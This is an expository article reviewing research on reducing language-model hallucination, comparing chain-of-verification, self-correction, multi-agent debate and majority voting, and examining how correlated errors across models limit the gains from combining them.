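If a model's own text stops it from seeing an error, one remedy is to hide the text. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

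1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, it lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and others.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers each question in a new context that contains neither the draft nor the other questions. It now gives Clinton's birthplace as Chicago.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version, without Clinton.

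If the context window contains the statement that Clinton was born in New York, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where she was born. Without that statement, the answer depends only on the question and the model's weights.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. On list questions like the one above, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right. When the model answered separate questions about individual names, about 70% of its answers were right. So it often had the knowledge to reject a name it had just listed.

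The share of correct names rose from 17% to 29% when the model checked its draft with the draft in view, and to 36% when the draft was hidden. With the draft hidden, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

The trade-off was better for biographies. The share of supported facts rose from 56% to 61% when the model could see its draft while answering the checking questions, to 64% when the draft was hidden, and to 71% when the model also compared each new answer with the draft in a separate step. The average biography shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3. These figures imply that wrong facts per biography roughly halved, from about 7 to 3.5, while the number of right ones hardly changed. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not compare the method with a majority vote, and the extra questions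 require more computation.

Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, because a model tends to agree with whatever claim a question contains.

Schwartz's attempt to check *Varghese* had both weaknesses. He asked a yes-or-no question, whether the case was real, and he asked it in the conversation that had produced the case. With chain-of-verification, the model would have started from an empty context and answered a question such as which decision begins at the page of the Federal Reporter that ChatGPT had cited. A different decision appears there. If the model had named it, comparing that answer with the original citation in the last step would have exposed the conflict, and the model could have dropped the citation.

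It might not have worked, because few models are likely to know the Federal Reporter page by page, and one that doesn't could invent another case. A question that mentions *Varghese* by name may also lead the model to make up the same details again. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that, without external data, chain-of-verification may confirm a wrong answer. At best, the method could give a reason to doubt *Varghese*, but it could not establish that the decision did not exist.

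### When is checking easier than producing?

The clearest recent evidence comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which had five newer models review their own answers. One task was SAT, a type of logic puzzle whose solution must satisfy every condition in a list. A condition might be "A is true or B is false". A proposed solution can be checked in a single pass through the list, even when finding one takes a long search.

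The second look removed about two thirds of the errors on SAT. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%, without changing any right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 97% to 100%, so self-correction can help even a very accurate model if the check is reliable enough.

The same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, behaved very differently on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. It corrected about 12% of its wrong answers but changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its score rose only because it had few right answers to lose. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% would fall to about 22%.

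Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy it is to check answers to different kinds of reasoning problem. Self-correction tended to help more when answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match). On problems that were neither checkable nor heavy on reasoning, such as recommending a film, self-correction made almost no difference or did harm. The study did not include a majority vote for comparison, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

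A proposed solution to a SAT problem is easy to check because the question contains everything the checker needs. Long answers are also easier to check than to produce, though to a lesser degree, because a model can check one claim at a time, as the list of politicians shows. Isolated facts have neither advantage. Kalai and colleagues' argument implies that if a birthday is missing from the training text, a model can't recognise the right date any better than it can produce it, so arguing with itself won't help.

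Schwartz's brief contained both kinds of problem. A model could usefully recheck whether a lawsuit was filed within a stated time limit, because it would have the dates and the limit. But checking whether *Varghese* existed would require a record the model did not have.

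## Does debate among several models beat a simple vote?

A model that argues with itself can usually see its own draft, whereas the agents in a multi-agent debate answer separately before reading each other's work. The agents are usually copies of one model, but one copy may find the right answer when the others fail, and the others may recognise that it is correct once they read it.

The first step of a debate already produces several answers, and a program can pick the most common one without any discussion. Debate is worth the extra computation only if it does better than this simple vote.

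### How a debate runs

With three agents and three rounds, the procedure goes like this:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent gets the question again, along with the other agents' answers and reasoning, and keeps or revises its own answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 with the revised answers.
4. A program takes the commonest final answer.

Suppose three agents calculate 12 + 7 × 3. Two multiply first and get 33, and the third adds first and gets 57. Debate may correct the third agent, but the vote was already right. If two agents get 57 and one gets 33, the vote is wrong, and debate can fix it only if the majority accepts the lone agent's reasoning. To beat a vote, debate has to correct wrong majorities more often than it overturns right ones.

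Yilun Du and colleagues, who introduced this procedure in 2023, tested it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They reported better arithmetic and fewer false statements in biographies and answers to factual questions than with a single model. Many later studies also compared debate with one answer from one model, although a debate with three agents and three rounds generates nine answers.

### Why discussion may leave accuracy where it was

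*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses a mathematical model of debate to separate the effect of discussion from that of voting. In the model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. For each peer answer the agent reads, it adds one to that answer's count.

An agent with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. It then hears from one peer, who is right with probability 0.6. If the peer is right, the counts become 4 to 2 and the belief rises to 0.667. If the peer is wrong, the counts become 3 to 3 and the belief falls to 0.5. The agent's average belief afterward is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as before.

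Such a process is a martingale, meaning that the belief moves up and down but its expected value after the next round equals its current value. The theorem requires that an agent's belief match the average belief of the peers it reads, which is true at the start for copies of one model.

If the peer is better informed, with counts of 4 to 1, it is right with probability 0.8, and the agent's expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.633. But the peer also reads the agent's answer, and its own expected belief falls from 0.8 to 0.767, so the average of the two stays at 0.7. Choi and colleagues prove a related result for groups of unequal agents.

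Voting, by contrast, improves the odds of a right answer. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time and there are two possible answers, the majority is right 68% of the time. In a large vote, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes, as long as each agent is more likely to give it than any other answer.

The theorem describes each agent's belief and doesn't directly cover the vote taken after a debate. That vote can be worse than one taken before the debate, because agents that have read each other's answers tend to answer alike. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, derive a bound in which N agents whose answers have correlation ρ count as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five agents count as about 1.7 independent ones.

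Choi and colleagues ran five agents on seven benchmarks. These are the average scores when every agent reads every other:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote in the second row uses the agents' answers from before the debate, so the extra rounds added computation and lowered the score. The drop was largest in arithmetic, where Qwen scored 99% with a vote and 67% after five rounds of debate. On professional medicine questions, debate scored about a point higher than the vote.

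The theorem doesn't account for the content of the arguments, so a peer that writes out a proof counts the same as one that guesses. Real agents can read the working, and an agent that is reminded to multiply before adding has a reason to change its answer no matter how many peers agree. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out useful debate, but it shows that tallying peers' answers doesn't help on average, so any gain has to come from judging what they wrote.

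### What happens at equal budgets?

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) is the largest recent test. It ran 23 open models, from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, and had them write biographies of 40 computer scientists. In the debates, three agents argued for three rounds. The simple vote took nine independent answers from the same model and chose the most common one.

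| Task | One agent | Debate | Nine independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Biographies | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% |

Debate beat a single agent on tasks where there was much room to improve, but it didn't beat a simple vote over nine answers by a statistically significant margin on any task. The vote was clearly better on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

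The biography scores are the share of correct claims among those that a reference article could confirm or contradict. Writing biographies is the task closest to everyday hallucination, and debate hardly improved the scores. The nine-point lead for independent writing is less certain because it depends on how the judges pooled nine separate biographies.

Debate did improve the agents' accuracy somewhat. 7.6% of their answers changed from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong, which is better than the martingale predicts. In a separate test with teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange, then stayed flat through five rounds. But voting on more independent answers improved accuracy by at least as much.

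Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that could have biased earlier studies against debate. Transcripts grow with every round, and some reasoning models ran out of room in the context window and returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 points after the researchers reran the affected tests with a larger window.

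Nine answers each is still not quite an equal budget, because debating agents also have to read. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would use as many tokens as a debate:

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of an ordinary call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The formula holds if agents read only the previous round. If r is 0.5, three agents over three rounds use as many tokens as 15 independent answers. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens as the nine answers and took 1.6 times as long.

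*Think More or Read More?* (2026) makes the same point with a theorem. Under a fixed token limit, an agent that uses tokens to read its peers has fewer left for thinking. Under the paper's assumptions, a vote therefore does at least as well as debate unless reading peers raises the highest accuracy an agent could reach with unlimited thinking. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared agents that debated with agents that corrected their own work alone. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens for similar or worse accuracy.

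Results differ between studies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies, comparing multi-agent systems with baselines that sampled several answers or used the same budget. The multi-agent systems did better on average in one study and worse in the other eight, and the average difference was 4.2 points in the baselines' favour. Multi-agent systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they tied or lost when the single model could also sample several answers.

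### Which questions does debate rescue?

An average can hide large differences between questions. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) limited two models with about 8 billion parameters to 960 generated tokens per question. Each model answered once, took a vote among three answers, or held a debate between two agents with a moderator.

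| Test and model | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate beat the vote only with Llama on MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to combine several facts. Even there, debate used far more of its budget than the vote did, although the two budgets were nominally equal. The GSM8K results are hard to interpret because Ministral sometimes produced broken arithmetic when sampling at the temperature used for voting, and the limit of 192 tokens for each agent's first answer may have hurt debate.

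The methods often succeeded on different questions. A program that could always pick the method with the right answer would score about 14 points higher on MuSiQue than the best single method, but it is hard to know in advance which method to pick. A simple rule of debating only when all three votes differed gained 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, too little to rule out chance.

The Llama results show why the rule misses so much:

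| Three votes on MuSiQue | Questions | Wrong votes corrected by debate | Right votes spoiled by debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three votes differ, debate can do little harm because the vote is seldom right. But 31 of the 47 rescues were on questions where at least two votes agreed on a wrong answer. The paper says that two thirds of the rescues followed a unanimous wrong vote, but by its own counts 17 of 47 (36%) did. The two-thirds figure also includes two-against-one votes.

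To reduce hallucination, it may be better for a system to abstain when its models disagree than to have them debate. When Llama's three answers all differed, the vote was right 16% of the time and debate was right 35% of the time. A system that debated those questions would still answer about two thirds of them falsely, while one that abstained would give no false answers. Debate can also hide the initial disagreement. If three agents each invent a different court decision, then read each other's answers and settle on *Varghese*, a program that checks only the final answers will find them unanimous. A debate system should therefore keep the first answers, even if it never shows them to the user.

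### When can an argument beat a headcount?

In principle, debate has a clear advantage over voting when agents hold different evidence. Suppose three agents each see one coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Each agent can only guess, and a vote only combines their guesses. If they tell each other what they saw, all three can answer correctly. But if every agent receives the same prompt, their messages can't add information about the answer beyond what the prompt contains. The messages can still help a model use the information it has, because working through a problem takes computation.

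Current models sometimes fail to share or combine information that is divided among them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the clues to multiple-choice problems among agents running one open model. The agents scored below chance, and worse than agents that received messages with mismatched content. This result comes from a single model, but it shows that giving agents different information isn't always enough.

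Another theory explains how debate could help even without private evidence. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 proof by Hu, Tan and colleagues that treats each response as evidence about a hidden concept, such as the correct way to read the question. An agent starts with odds for each concept and multiplies those odds by how strongly each response supports that concept.

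Two of three agents might support a wrong reading with weak arguments, each twice as likely to appear if that reading were correct. The third might support the right reading with a strong argument, ten times as likely to appear if the right reading were correct. If the two readings start at even odds, the combined evidence favours the right one by 10 to 4, a probability of 71%, although it loses the vote two to one.

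The proof requires at least one agent to begin with a response that fits the true concept better than any other. It also assumes that the responses are independent once the concept is fixed. That is doubtful for copies of one model, since two weak arguments may come from the same misconception and should then count only once. Finally, the proof assumes that agents weigh arguments correctly, which is the point in question.

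Yoa and colleagues regard the two theories as compatible, with debate neutral in some situations and corrective in others. Their system starts with one agent and calls in another only when the first assigned low probability to some part of its answer or spread its probability over many tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored as follows:

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
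|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote of seven | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Three agents, two rounds | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Second agent only when unsure | 87.2% | 1,100 |
| Vote of five runs of the selective system | 88.0% | 5,400 |

In the last row, the selective system beat the plain vote by 1.6 points, or eight problems, on a nearly equal budget. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the selective system scored 74.2% and the vote 73.8%. The GPT-4.1-mini results may have a scoring problem, because the model did better on a collection of only the hardest problems (80%) than on MATH-500 (73%). On the hardest problems, ordinary debate also beat the vote, by 86.4% to 84.7%, but used about two and a half times as many tokens.

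### Can better debaters win?

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the standard debate procedure in two ways. They sampled ten first answers and started the debate with five chosen to be as different from one another as possible. They also trained agents to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 and to take the other agents' scores into account.

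Choosing varied starting answers makes it more likely that at least one is right. With Qwen2.5 7B, the share of debates that began with at least one right answer rose from 79% to 91%. The accompanying proof that variety helps is limited because it assumes that debates with more distinct answers are at least as likely to succeed. Choosing for variety also discards information about which answer was most common.

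Belief may no longer be a martingale when agents give more weight to confident answers. Suppose right answers are confident enough to count double for the earlier agent with counts of 3 to 2. Hearing a right answer then raises its belief to 5/7, or 0.714, while hearing a wrong one still lowers it to 0.5. Its expected belief becomes 0.63 instead of 0.6. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer tends to rise whenever more confident answers are more often right. If agents are most confident when they are wrong, the same weighting would spread errors.

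With both changes, debate beat a majority vote on every test for both models, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 93.2% with the improved debate, 90.8% with the vote and 84.7% with ordinary debate. Agents trained only to pick the best answer, without the confidence reward, did worse on nearly every test, so the confidence scores probably contributed. However, the improved debates generated about 30 answers per question, while the vote used five. Training may also have made the agents better at answering, and the main results don't include a vote among the trained agents to check this.

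Other ways of creating variety have done less well. Ferreira and colleagues gave agents personas, such as a Zen master who communicates in koans, to make them reason differently. The most varied teams scored 1.3 to 4.4 points below ordinary debaters on the four question benchmarks. Nearly identical personas lowered scores even more, by 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA. Playing any role therefore seems to distract a small model, and variety seems to make up for some of the loss. Sampling agents at different temperatures made no measurable difference.

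Liu and colleagues trained models to judge arguments. During training, a model solved a mathematics problem several times, then read two of its own solutions and had to produce a correct final answer. In the most successful version, the two solutions reached the model's two most common answers and were shown in random order, so the model couldn't succeed by always relying on the first.

Their theory adds a "private critique" to Choi and colleagues' model. After reading its peers' arguments, an agent also adds counts based on its own assessment of them. Suppose our agent hears one peer and adds one such count. The average belief stays at 0.6 if that count goes to the right answer 60% of the time, but rises to 0.63 if it does so 80% of the time. The gains shrink in later rounds because each new count changes a larger total by less.

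These are the average scores on four sets of mathematics problems, with five agents and one round of debate after their first answers:

| Model and training | Vote | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, standard | 52.8% | 52.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to judge | 54.2% | 57.7% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, standard | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained to judge | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 |

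This is the best evidence that discussion itself can add something, because the vote and the debate in each row use the same model. Their budgets still differ, since the debate produced ten answers and the vote five, and the debating agents also had to read one another's answers. The study separately reports votes with more samples. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger trained model scored 37.9% with debate and 43.4% with a vote of 32. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, a vote of 20 would use about as many tokens as the debate if r is again 0.5, but the published comparisons don't include a vote of that size.

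### Answers that no program can count

A vote needs answers that a program can match, such as a number or a letter. Two summaries of the same article are rarely identical, even if both are accurate. When Choi and colleagues tested debate on news summaries, they therefore tracked the best agent's score in each round. Its word overlap with a human-written summary changed little, from 27.6 for the best single agent to 28.3 after three rounds of debate. Word overlap doesn't measure truth, so this result is weak evidence on whether debate removed false statements.

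Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests a better baseline for judging debate on free text. Several agents write independent drafts, and one further call reads them all and writes the final version. This still involves reading other agents' work, but only once. If it does as well as a debate that uses the same number of tokens, the debate's extra rounds are unnecessary.

### Grok 4.20 as a commercial case

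A claim that the multi-agent version of xAI's Grok 4.20 cuts hallucination by 65% has no traceable first-hand source. Even if the figure is accurate, it needs a stated baseline. A multi-agent product could hallucinate less because its agents correct each other, or because it samples more answers, searches more, or abstains more often.

Grok 4.20's record on AA-Omniscience doesn't show whether debate helps, because it is not evidence for the multi-agent version, which xAI offers separately. To show that debate helps, a tester would have to compare the multi-agent version with independent answers from the same underlying model, using the same tools and number of tokens, and count abstentions separately from right answers.

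## Do several models make different mistakes?

Voting and debate can correct an error only if some agents are right when others are wrong. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 83.7% of questions. The Marquis de Condorcet published this argument for majority voting in 1785.

Now suppose all the agents give the same wrong answer to 20% of the questions. A vote can then be right on at most 80% of questions, however many agents take part. If each agent is still right 70% of the time overall and the agents' other errors are independent, a majority vote of five agents is right on 78.7% of questions.

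### How many independent votes is a team worth?

The formula in Liu and colleagues' bound on debate comes from survey sampling, and it also applies to teams of different models. It counts n models as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two models' errors, averaged over every pair of models. To calculate it, a researcher marks each question 1 if a model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. An r of 0 means that one model's failure on a question doesn't help predict another's, while an r of 1 means that all the models fail on the same questions. With five models and an r of 0.6, the formula gives 5/3.4, or about 1.5 votes. Adding more models can't raise the result above 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

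Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine models from seven companies. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

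A vote can still be useful when the effective number of voters is small. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data. They were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every member. The formula measures how much correlation increases the random variation in a vote count, not how often the right answer wins. In the example with the shared 20%, r is 0.58 and the five agents count as 1.5, but their majority is right 78.7% of the time, slightly more often than the majority of three independent agents would be (78.4%).

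The formula also doesn't account for which wrong answers the models give. If two of five models are right and the other three give three different wrong answers, the right answer still gets the most votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes this point about open-ended reasoning, where many wrong answers are possible. Shared errors harm a vote most when the models also choose the same wrong answer.

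### Do models choose the same wrong answers?

Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random.

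When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same option if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

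Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. Unrelated models can pick the same wrong option because it looks plausible, and this harms a vote as much as a shared flaw in the models would. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error, which makes them look worse than they are.

The same pattern appears in law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, without documents or internet access. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

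Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help because the models fail together. The models' unequal quality is probably also part of the reason. The weakest scored 0.577 and the average was about 0.75. The vote beat that average by almost ten points and did better than 11 of the 15 models. Voting would help someone who didn't know which model to trust, but it would be less accurate than using Gemini, the best model, alone.

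At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but each question had four options, and 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. So the figure doesn't show that the group "knows" the answer, although the paper takes it as a sign of this. Voting also can't supply information that all the models lack, and some of the hardest questions concerned a document they hadn't received or a ruling that was probably too recent for their training text.

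### A limit on combining 67 models

If every model in a group is wrong, any method that picks one of their answers is wrong too. Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, used this fact to calculate how much combining 67 models from 21 providers could help. All 67 models were wrong on the same 5.2% of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. Voting, or sending each problem to the most suitable model, could therefore reach an accuracy of at most 94.8%. A debate could exceed this limit only by producing an answer that no model gave at the start.

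The best single model scored 83.6%, and nearly a third of its errors were on problems that all the other models also got wrong. The rest could in principle be corrected, but a system would need a way to identify which model was right. In a separate test with 15 models, Chen built four programs to choose a model for each question, and none did reliably better than always using the best model.

The 5.2% is based on only 17 problems. The best score is also low for 2026, since the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 80% on MATH-500 in Yoa and colleagues' tests. The automatic grader may have rejected some correct answers, which would make the models seem to fail together more often than they did.

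Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often the whole group fails. The table illustrates why with a small example, listing which of three models are wrong on each of four questions in two cases.

| Question | Wrong in case A | Wrong in case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | None |
| 2 | First | First and second |
| 3 | Second | First and third |
| 4 | Third | Second and third |

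In both cases each model gets two questions wrong, each pair of models fails together on exactly one question, and r is zero. Yet a majority vote is right on three questions in case A and only one in case B. No method of choosing among the models' answers could beat the vote in case A, because all three models fail on the first question. In case B, a perfect chooser would get every question right. A developer who wants to know whether a vote will help should therefore test the vote itself on questions with known answers.

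The form of the question also affects whether models all fail together. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. All the models got the same 10 questions wrong without options, but no question was missed by every model when options were given. When many models choose from a short list, one of them is likely to pick the right option by luck, so multiple-choice tests can hide questions that none of the models can answer. Most questions people ask chatbots in everyday use don't come with options.

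### Accuracy against independence

A second model is useful if it makes few errors and if its errors differ from the first model's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate these two qualities. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and r is 0.36. Chance gives 4% and correlation adds 5.8%, so both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing the second model with an equally accurate one from another family, which lowers r to 0.26, reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but choosing a second model that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%.

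The measurements fit this arithmetic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families with probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Coming from a different family is therefore a weak reason to choose a second model, especially if it is less accurate.

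### Three roles for one model

Many debate systems give copies of one model different roles to produce different opinions. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested this approach on deciding whether a supplied text supports a claim, a task central to hallucination. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat read the same claim and text. One acted as a skeptic looking for contradictions, one as an advocate looking for support, and one as a domain expert checking whether the text covered every part of the claim. They debated for two rounds, and a fixed program combined their final verdicts, usually by majority.

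Ji compared the panel with a single GPT-5 mini on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 mini alone | Three roles | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC, subtly edited Wikipedia facts | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 |
| Composed, four claims joined together | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 |
| RAGTruth, answers written from supplied documents | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 |
| HaluEval, invented answers to questions | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 |
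| WiCE, claims from Wikipedia articles | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 |
| SciFact, scientific claims | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 |

Only the differences on VitaminC, Composed and SciFact were too large to attribute to chance. None of them measures the effect of debate, because the panel and the single judge used different models. When Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model as the single judge, the panel went from leading by 8.5 points on VitaminC to trailing by 1.3. A proper test would compare the panel with GPT-5.5 Chat working alone.

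The measurements taken inside the panel don't have this problem. Ji scored how much the meaning of each second-round argument differed from everything in the first round, on a scale where zero means nothing new. The median was 0.07. The agents' confidence changed little between rounds and was a poor guide to whether they were right.

Ji then tested seven rewritten versions of the role prompts on 120 new claims to see whether better instructions would help. The original panel got 53% of the claims right and the best version got 59%. The seven extra right answers were all on claims where the original panel had abstained, which counted as an error. Every version got the remaining 49 claims wrong. Voting among the versions could not have improved on the best one, because it was right whenever any of the others was. These claims were evidently hard, since the panel averaged 74% across the six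 benchmarks.

The roles shared most of their errors. The correlation between errors was 0.86 for the advocate and the domain expert, 0.65 for the skeptic and the expert, and 0.52 for the skeptic and the advocate. By the formula for effective votes, the three roles were equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes. The skeptic was the most independent, but the program let any two roles that agreed decide the verdict, so the advocate and the expert could outvote it.

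Discussion sometimes helped. On WiCE, agents that could see the earlier round were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% when Ji hid it. The arguments contained little that was new, but rereading them may still have drawn the agents' attention to details in the text.

Estimates of quantities show more directly how agents can reach agreement without becoming more accurate. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%, because most of the error on a given question was common to all 30. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93%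 but left the shared error almost unchanged, and the teams often converged on a number that was off by more than a factor of ten.

### What does mixing models add?

Teams of different models correct one another more often. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities in mixed teams, compared with 42.9% in teams of one model. One would expect this if a minority with different training is more likely to have a good argument.

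Mixed teams did better by voting than by debating. Across 80 teams of three models, debate scored 88.4%, while a vote over nine independent answers from the same models scored 89.4%. Some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by more than ten points on knowledge questions, and here too voting did better than debate. The benefit came from having different models and didn't require discussion.

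Combining models can also give worse results than using the strongest one alone. Chen tried every trio from a pool of 15 models and found that a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member on a hard test, and 2 points below on easier ones. But when the models had similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated answers.

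Combining models of similar accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain, however. In *SLMJury* (2026), Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava used small models to mark other models' answers. When they formed trios from the five best markers, voting added only 0.06 points. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

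Choosing models that write differently may work better than choosing models from different companies. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts and compressed them. If two models' answers compress much better together than apart, they share patterns. The researchers used this as a measure of similarity, after correcting for length and character frequency.

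Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the average correlation was a modest −0.22. Teams of five chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable teams, and slightly more right ones. Teams answered only when three models agreed, so part of the improvement probably came from answering fewer questions. Choosing teams this way doesn't require an answer key, which makes it practical for developers who can't test every possible team.

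### Disagreement as a warning

A second model can be useful even if it never changes an answer. In Kohli's test, the majority answer was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63.1% when at least one gave a different answer. This supports abstaining when models disagree.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, obtain a similar warning without asking the second model for an answer. The second model reads the first one's answer, and a program records the probability it assigned to each token. In their example, one model states that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the other gives "1942" a low probability. The program averages these probabilities across the answer and converts them into a surprise score. An average of 0.9 gives a score of about 1.1, and an average of 0.01 gives 100. (The average is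 geometric, so one very unlikely token has a large effect.)

On MMLU, a wrong answer got a higher surprise score than a right one 73% of the time, where 50% would be chance. For the first model's uncertainty about its own answer, the figure was 59%. The surprise score has the largest advantage when the first model is confidently wrong, because that model's own probabilities then don't indicate an error. On some reading and trivia tests, the model's own uncertainty worked as well or better. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to leading models, whose errors are more alike.

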